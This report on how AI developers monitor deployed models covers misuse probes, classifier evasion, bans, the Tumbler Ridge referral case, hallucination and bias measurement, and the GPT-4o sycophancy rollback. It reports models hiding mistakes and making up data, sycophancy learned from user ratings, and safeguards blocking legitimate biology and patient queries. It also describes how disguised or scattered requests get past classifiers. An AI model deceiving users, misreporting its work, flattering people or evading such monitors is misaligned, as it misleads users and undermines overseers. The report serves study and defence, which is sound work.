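The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. But its 0.7% false-positive rate would produce seven million false flags in a billion ordinary requests, so it needs a second stage. Kramár and colleagues tried a cascade that uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors overall than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

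Some misses result from how the researchers set the thresholds. They counted a percentage point of false flags on ordinary requests as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. Other misses result from the probe's design. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. One that used the highest-scoring tokens caught all of them, but it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

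Alfano and colleagues at the developer Reflection AI built a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They tested it on long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model calibrated to the same target false positive rate, caught 72.7%. On ordinary coding sessions, the probe's false positive rate was 0.56%.

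They also replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the company's model. About 8.3% of the attempts had originally succeeded, and only 0.56% would have both succeeded and escaped the probe, but at least one successful attack got past it for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. These results probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat, since the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. The researchers also excluded passages that the AI model used for labelling could not clearly classify as harmful or harmless, which are the cases a real monitor would find hardest.

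The probe did less well on single requests, catching 78.7% of harmful ones and flagging 5.7% of benign ones. Text classifiers did better on these when the researchers allowed few false positives. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor, alongside the four that ran Beam, reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the existing processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

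The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to allow 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures reflect both trained refusals and monitoring, so they do not show the monitor's own recall. About one in six harmful requests still got some kind of answer, though SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that such answers vary greatly in risk.

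Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This finding is reassuring about the worst attacks, but it does not show what share of ordinary misuse the classifiers catch.

### The same words for different purposes

A bank might hire someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that person could ask a chatbot exactly the same questions a thief would. A classifier given only the text of those questions scores both people the same, so however capable it is, it has to block both or neither.

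Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as making ransomware, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, are dangerous but also part of many security professionals' work.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, help defenders more often than attackers.
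- **Benign uses** include debugging and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic aims to block the first two groups. It also blocks a large share of the third and sometimes part of the fourth, as a "safety margin" against harmful requests that look harmless. A wider margin catches more attackers but also blocks more legitimate work.

Biology poses the same problem because legitimate research can involve pathogens and toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked and redirected to Opus 5, a less capable model.

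In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced these diversions by about 85%. If the new version still catches everything the old one correctly caught, at least that share of the original diversions was unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not report recall for either version. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their work.

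Blocking so much is defensible if, as Anthropic says, the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner, and biologists could still use the weaker one. But the safeguards also blocked patients trying to understand their test results, who could do little to prove that they meant no harm. Anthropic later chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

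Developers can reduce the conflict by finding out who is asking. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security workers more permissive safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. But anyone who takes over an approved account gets the same access, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

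Even an approved user could split up a harmful project, like the ransom job, so that each request looks innocent.

### What theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient external filter can catch every harmful prompt that is recognisable from its text. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that work on it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

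The theorem assumes that the filter, when in use, cannot inspect the model's weights or internal workings, although its designers may experiment with the model beforehand. It also relies on a common assumption in cryptography that some puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Finally, it requires the filter to be faster than the model, which is realistic because a company with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could offer that to users instead.

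Ball and colleagues proved a related result for filters that read responses: there can be a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful responses, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This matters most when the harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a long business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of client. It is less worrying for weapons instructions that an expert would recognise.

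The theorem shows that an unfilterable model can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in contrived ways. They argue that flaws that once seemed artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

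Anthropic's first classifiers had a milder form of the problem. When an attacker scattered a request through a longer text, the model could piece it together but the prompt classifier did not. The exchange classifier did better, partly because it could also check the answer as the model generated it. Disguising requests also made the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and more capable models will probably handle disguises better.

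Probes avoid one of the theorem's assumptions because they read the model's internal activity. If the model's activations encode the real meaning of a disguised request, a probe may be able to detect it. Developers adopted probes largely to save money, but the theorem is another reason to monitor internal activity. It does not guarantee that a probe will work, and Google's probe missed 42.5% of the new AI-written disguises.

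Better engineering has so far made a large difference despite the theorem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The failures measured here have more ordinary causes than cryptography, such as unfamiliar disguises, badly chosen averages and thresholds set to avoid flagging innocent users. Developers can improve on all of these, because the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not predict how often a particular filter will fail. The theorem applies most directly to a deployer that buys access to a powerful model through an API and guards it with a small text filter, since the filter is weaker than the model and has no access to its internals.

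## From a flagged account to a ban or a police report

After an automated system flags an account, someone has to decide what the user was doing and how to respond. Banning the user or reporting them to the police requires stronger evidence than blocking a reply, because a wrongful ban takes away an innocent user's account and a wrongful report may send police officers to their home.

### Review, ban, referral and appeal

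OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the rest of the conversation and the user's behavior over time. The surrounding text might show that a question about guns is for a crime novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules or pass the case on for closer review. Most flags for rare kinds of misuse are false, so much of this work is clearing innocent people.

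When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The process it describes has no separate warning stage. Users can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews its decision.

A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to Mother Jones (2026), the company said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without showing them the conversation.

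Companies have good reason to be cautious about referring users to the police, because an appeal can reverse a ban but not a police visit. OpenAI was cautious about such referrals in June 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

That month, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits. Mother Jones reported that staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for reporting. OpenAI banned the account and did not report it.

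On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The following week, the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the earlier ban, and other outlets then reported it, including Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

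Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, and had not found "credible and imminent planning". The letter also disclosed that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back had missed a second account that Van Rootselaar used. The company found that account only after her name became public.

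OpenAI had by then changed its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria take into account that a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to the chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account under these criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. She didn't mention reviewing old bans in the letter. A company that lowers its threshold could apply the new one to people it has already banned, if it still has their conversations.

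Victims' families and OpenAI disagree about who decided not to tell the police. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. According to these complaints, OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The plaintiffs in one complaint make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Altman has apologised to the town for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

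The dispute matters beyond the lawsuits because the two accounts call for different remedies. If reviewers applied the threshold correctly and it was too high, the new criteria address the problem. If executives overruled the reviewers, the criteria were not the main fault, and changing them won't prevent a repeat. As of April, nobody had published the chat logs from June 2025, so outsiders could not judge how alarming they were.

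According to a November investigation by the journalist Mark Follman, relayed in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026), ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice about weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right, the model's trained refusals failed in addition to the referral process.

Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had taken guns from the house and later returned them. She did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. The police might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it, but they could have read it alongside that history, which OpenAI's reviewers presumably could not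 see.

### What Canada has required since

Canadian authorities have investigated, sued and proposed a law, but Parliament had not passed the government's online harms bill by early December 2026. In July, the RCMP described its investigation as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*).

In May, four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation into OpenAI's handling of personal information. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, noted that OpenAI had greatly reduced the personal information it used to train new models. But according to paNOW, he said that the shooting raised "a separate issue", the duty of organisations to disclose risks to the authorities.

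British Columbia announced in September that it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

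The federal government introduced the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) on 10 June. It covers chatbots that have many users or that the government designates as risky. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The operator would also have to tell a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, and the circumstances of each. A public version would omit the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

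As introduced, the bill does not require chatbot operators to report a dangerous user to the police or to search conversations for harmful content. Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, so Parliament could have written a similar duty for threats of violence. Such a duty may still come through regulations, which the bill lets the government make for situations in which a user expresses violent intentions. The law firm network GALA also notes that the regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

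The bill would require a social media company that removes content inciting violence to preserve it for a year. The chatbot rules contain no such requirement, although investigators may need a banned user's conversations just as much.

A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses in early December and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

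### The argument over a lower threshold

Threat assessment professionals tend to worry about what companies don't report. Before many mass shootings, a relative, teacher or colleague noticed something alarming, but nobody connected the warning signs. Chatbots make this problem worse because usually only the developer can see a threat typed to one. Strangers can see and report a threat on social media, but if a chatbot's developer doesn't report a threat, nobody else is likely to.

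The old threshold also required specific details that many dangerous people never provide. A user may spend weeks on violent scenarios without naming a school or a day. OpenAI's reviewers had only what the user typed, while a threat assessment team with police and mental health expertise can talk to the family and check for weapons.

Banning a user without reporting them to the police may be the worst of the available choices. The user learns that someone noticed, the company can no longer see what they do next, and nobody else has the job of watching. One Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the person to "some alternative chatbot".

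One argument against a lower threshold is that most reports to the police would be about harmless people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by April 2026. If OpenAI reported one user in 100,000 each year, the police would receive about 8,000 reports annually. If ten of those reported users would otherwise have attacked someone, there would be 799 reports about harmless people for each one about an attacker. Some of the harmless people would be novelists or people with intrusive thoughts that they would never act on. OpenAI has said that involving the police unnecessarily can distress individuals and families.

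Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police have often responded badly to real ones. He still thinks AI companies should be liable if their products encourage violence.

State involvement also raises a constitutional question. The Charter Statement for the Canadian bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times warned about chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some who want help with violent thoughts may stop mentioning those thoughts or move to an unmonitored model.

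The harm done by 799 false reports for each real one depends largely on how the reports are handled. The threshold for reporting should be very high if armed officers respond to each report, but a much lower threshold is defensible if a trained assessor first checks existing records and perhaps makes a phone call. In Tumbler Ridge, such a check would have turned up the fire and the seized guns. It is hard to be more precise without figures for how many users OpenAI reports, how many of those reports lead to action, and how many violent users it never notices. The Canadian bill would supply the first of these missing figures.

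### Why banned users come back

A company bans an account to exclude the person using it, but that person can open another. To recognise someone who returns, the company can compare email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, devices and network addresses. A determined user can change most of these, and looser matching can block other people, since family members may share a computer and a whole school may share a network address.

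Van Rootselaar's second account fits a common pattern. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around bans on digital platforms and carry on. In one recent case, someone got around a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

A criminal can also use an account that somebody else opened, either by stealing a business's login details or by buying access from a reseller who passes customers' requests through many accounts. The developer then sees the victim's or the reseller's account. Banning one of the reseller's accounts doesn't affect the customers, because their requests can go through the others. Requests from several customers may also arrive mixed together.

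On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all those it had seen. Ordinary defences may therefore protect victims better than further account bans.

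Companies can evade bans on a much larger scale than individuals. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes many requests. It is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

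In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Each account could look fairly ordinary, so Anthropic had to find what the accounts had in common. A company that expects to lose accounts can also treat each ban as a small business expense.

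Finally, a banned user can switch to another model. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. The code mostly used a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to do the monitoring. The account that fixed the code also mentioned models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. OpenAI could block the group from using ChatGPT, but it could not stop the tool from running on Llama.

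Bans still have some value. They interrupt a project, use up the user's time or money, and push the user towards other models, which may be weaker. They work better against careless or mildly motivated people than against those with money, patience or a strong reason to continue.

### What company threat reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports of misuse they have found, which usually describe what the users did, who they probably were and how the company responded. In the Peer Review case, OpenAI suspected a Chinese origin partly because the operators wrote in Chinese and kept mainland business hours. OpenAI found few signs that the group had published anything it wrote with ChatGPT, and could not see whether anyone had used the monitoring code. OpenAI wrote that assessing the effect would require information from others, including whoever operated the open models.

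OpenAI's case study *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One of them wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI called its evidence a "limited snapshot" drawn from a selection of the activity it had banned, and could not confirm that anybody had built the system.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) started instead with government-backed hacking groups that Google already tracked, and examined how they were using its Gemini model. It found that they worked faster but had not gained novel capabilities. Starting from known groups makes it easier to identify who is behind an account,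 but it cannot reveal a group that Google has never noticed.

Such reports help defenders look for the same methods. They are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common misuse is. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud. If it catches 90% of such accounts, it has missed about 111, but if it catches 1%, it has missed 99,000. A rise to 2,000 bans the next year could mean more fraud, better detection or the same fraudsters opening new accounts.

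OpenAI identified an account that it linked to the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, but only after the attack. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, according to court documents. These cases show that companies miss some dangerous users, but not how often, because journalists and police find such cases as a result of the attacks.

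A developer could better estimate the number of abusive accounts by comparing two separate searches, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose classifiers lead it to 400 abusive accounts and a search based on outside tips finds 100, with 20 accounts in both sets. The classifiers caught a fifth of the accounts that the tips revealed. If the two searches are independent, the classifiers also caught about a fifth of all abusive accounts, so the total is about 2,000 and the developer has missed about 1,520. The real total would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find careless users. Neither of OpenAI's case studies attempts an estimate like this.

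Such an estimate would leave out accounts OpenAI seldom examines. By April 2026, more than 9 million people were using ChatGPT through business plans. Those plans largely keep conversations away from OpenAI, although it reserves the right to monitor them for safety. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that this was often "a total blind spot". A threat assessor who had dealt with about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most were about possible violence in corporate workplaces.

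### Warnings between companies

When a banned user moves to a rival's chatbot, the rival usually has no information about them. Companies can partly fix this by sharing warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities in advanced models.

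Warnings about methods are the easiest to share. One company can describe a new jailbreak to another without identifying anyone, and the second can test its own model against it. Warnings about known files are also fairly easy to share. OpenAI uses hash-matching, in which software turns an image into a short code and compares it with a list of codes for forbidden images. Companies can exchange the codes without exchanging the images. Hash-matching doesn't work for conversations, because a person planning an attack will phrase things differently each time.

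Competition law allows a good deal of information sharing between AI companies. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from antitrust law, though Congress made the law temporary and has let it lapse at least once. Both were written for computer attacks, so they give less assurance to a company that wants to warn a rival about a violent user. The legal risk grows if competitors also discuss prices or release plans, or agree to refuse a customer.

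Privacy law is the larger obstacle to sharing names. Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This exception fits a call to the police about an imminent attack much better than a standing list of banned users shared with rival companies. Under the GDPR, email addresses and usually network addresses count as personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to pass them on.

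These limits also help keep a mistaken ban from spreading. If one company wrongly bans a toxicology student and the others copy its list, she loses access to all of them, and a successful appeal to the first may not reach the rest. A sensible compromise would be for companies to share methods widely, share names only in serious cases that a person has reviewed, and have a duty to pass on corrections. This would help most with people who move from one company's service to another's. Both of Van Rootselaar's known accounts were with OpenAI, so it did not need a rival's warning to connect them.

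## Finding false, biased and unintended behaviour in ordinary use

A model can invent a court case, flatter someone into a bad decision or delete the wrong file without an attacker's involvement, although attackers do sometimes cause false answers by planting material for a model to learn from or read. Banning accounts doesn't help a user who asks an innocent question and gets a wrong answer. False answers are also harder to spot than requests for ransomware, because they usually look just like true ones.

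### Why logs do not reveal wrong answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice with her new tablets, and it wrongly tells her that she can. The developer's log contains her question and a fluent, confident reply, but no correct answer to compare the reply with. Before release, the developer can test the model on questions with known answers, but in live traffic someone has to work out the right answer to each question, and sometimes nobody at the company can. For example, if a user asks for a summary of her meeting notes, only the people who were at the meeting may know that the summary leaves out the main decision.

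Users can't be relied on to catch false answers, because they often ask questions they don't know the answer to. One ChatGPT user quoted in Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* wondered how often they had accepted wrong information without checking it. Experts who spot a mistake may correct it without reporting it. Reported errors are therefore a skewed sample, and a thumbs-down can also mean that the user disliked a true answer.

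Because outputs vary, a developer who investigates a complaint by re-entering the prompt may get a correct reply, but this is weak evidence against the complaint. If the model gets the question wrong one time in ten, a single retry has a 90% chance of being correct. A fair test would also need the original conversation, system prompt and web pages, some of which the developer may not have.

Developers still use complaints. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on cases that users had flagged. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on user-flagged conversations, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. Such a test shows whether a developer has reduced the errors that people noticed, but it doesn't measure the error rate in everyday use, because the developer chose conversations that had gone wrong.

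### How many answers someone would have to check

Instead of waiting for complaints, a developer can pick answers at random and check them. If a share p of all answers is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Finding no faults in 300 checked answers therefore rules out a fault rate above about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked answers. At five minutes per answer, that is 2,500 hours of work. The result applies only to the model and the mix of questions at the time of the check, and Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring.

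The checkers also have to be good at noticing faults. If they notice only 70% of them, they need about 43,000 answers in which they find no fault to reach the same bound.

Comparing two versions of a model is much harder. Suppose an update reduces the rate of a fault from 10 to 7 in every 100,000 answers. The developer would have to check about 1.5 million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Developers therefore tend to measure progress on deliberately difficult prompts, where faults are common enough to count.

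Random sampling is also inefficient for finding a fault concentrated in one subject. If a model gets 1% of questions about tenancy law wrong, and those questions make up 1% of traffic, the fault affects one answer in 10,000. Someone who checked only answers about tenancy law would expect to find about one error per hundred. A tool such as Clio can sort conversations by topic, but someone still has to suspect that the model makes mistakes about tenancy law.

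### OpenAI's estimates from live traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI published two studies that used automated grading of live traffic, one on political bias and one on users in distress.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) began with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political perspectives. The company's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer for no good reason. OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic.

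OpenAI's distress study, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), used detailed written guides that defined the warning signs. Outside mental health experts reviewed these definitions, and an automated system looked for the signs in traffic.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages or responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with any sign of political bias | Not given | Under 0.01% |
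| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The bias figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The figure also depends on the score at which OpenAI counted a response as biased, and OpenAI did not state that score. Even its own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero. A grader that flags so few responses cannot be wrongly flagging many, but it may be missing a lot of mild bias. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested, so it may have failed to recognise the same biases as the model it was grading.

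The distress percentages measure how often ChatGPT faces a difficult conversation, not how often it handles one badly. They still represent many people, since 0.15% of 100 million weekly users is 150,000. As OpenAI acknowledges, the percentages are also sensitive to small measurement errors. If 0.01% of messages truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags another 0.01% of messages will report twice the real rate. A detector can also miss people. OpenAI later wrote that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages.

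OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in these conversations. It did not publish the rate itself, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

Clinicians also compared replies to especially challenging conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. An automated grader that imitates clinicians can't settle the cases on which they disagree.

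### Hallucination rates in 2026

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Published hallucination rates depend on the questions, the grader and what counts as one error, so a small change in method can change the rate as much as switching to a new model can.

Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September. Early copies reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About two hours later, the reported rates were 2% and 9.4%. Sol's reported rate thus went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, presumably without any change to either model. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance.

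An older test shows that the error rate depends heavily on whether claims or responses are counted. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, the subject of its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access graded the answers. Aigazine reported that 0.8% of the claims were wrong but 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be right because one response can make many claims. If a response makes seven claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, there is about a 5.5% chance that at least one is.

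A grader with web access can check some answers without being given the correct one. It can look up the date of a treaty, but it can't check a summary of a private meeting, and it may accept an error that many websites repeat.

By the same measure, 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% of GPT-5.1's. An update can make a model less accurate, so the test is worth repeating on every version.

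### Why there is no single measure of bias

People often disagree about what an unbiased answer to a political question would be, though they can usually agree on what would make a date wrong. OpenAI calls political bias in language models an open research problem.

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, using a method it calls Paired Prompts, which compares a model's answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Another approach is to ask users. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

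These methods can give different results for the same model. A model that curtly refused every political question might do well on paired prompts, because it would treat both sides equally, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for refusing. A model that accurately reported evidence unfavourable to one party might score well with OpenAI's grader and still seem slanted to that party's supporters.

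Measured bias also depends on the questions asked. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. The study began with American English and excluded answers that relied on web search, where the choice of sources could add its own bias.

Some kinds of bias can't be detected from a single conversation. A model might write slightly weaker job references for women than for men, even though each reference looks reasonable. To detect this, a tester would have to submit many pairs of requests that differ only in the person's name and compare the average strength of the references for men and women. Live traffic rarely contains such pairs, because the men and women described in real requests also differ in their jobs and experience.

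### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but it made the model obviously more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

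The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests on the new version, with generally good results. A small group of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the favourable results rather than its testers' impressions.

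The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have helped the test detect the fault.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Its staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

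Monitoring worked quickly here because the fault was widespread and people could recognise it. If the model had flattered only a few isolated users, and they had enjoyed it, the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good.

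### Searching old records for unintended actions

An agent's mistakes can be easier to find than a chatbot's, because actions leave traces such as a missing file or a connection to an outside computer. But the person who assigned the work often relies on the agent's own account of it. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) advises programmers to run the tests themselves before they accept a model's claim that a job is done.

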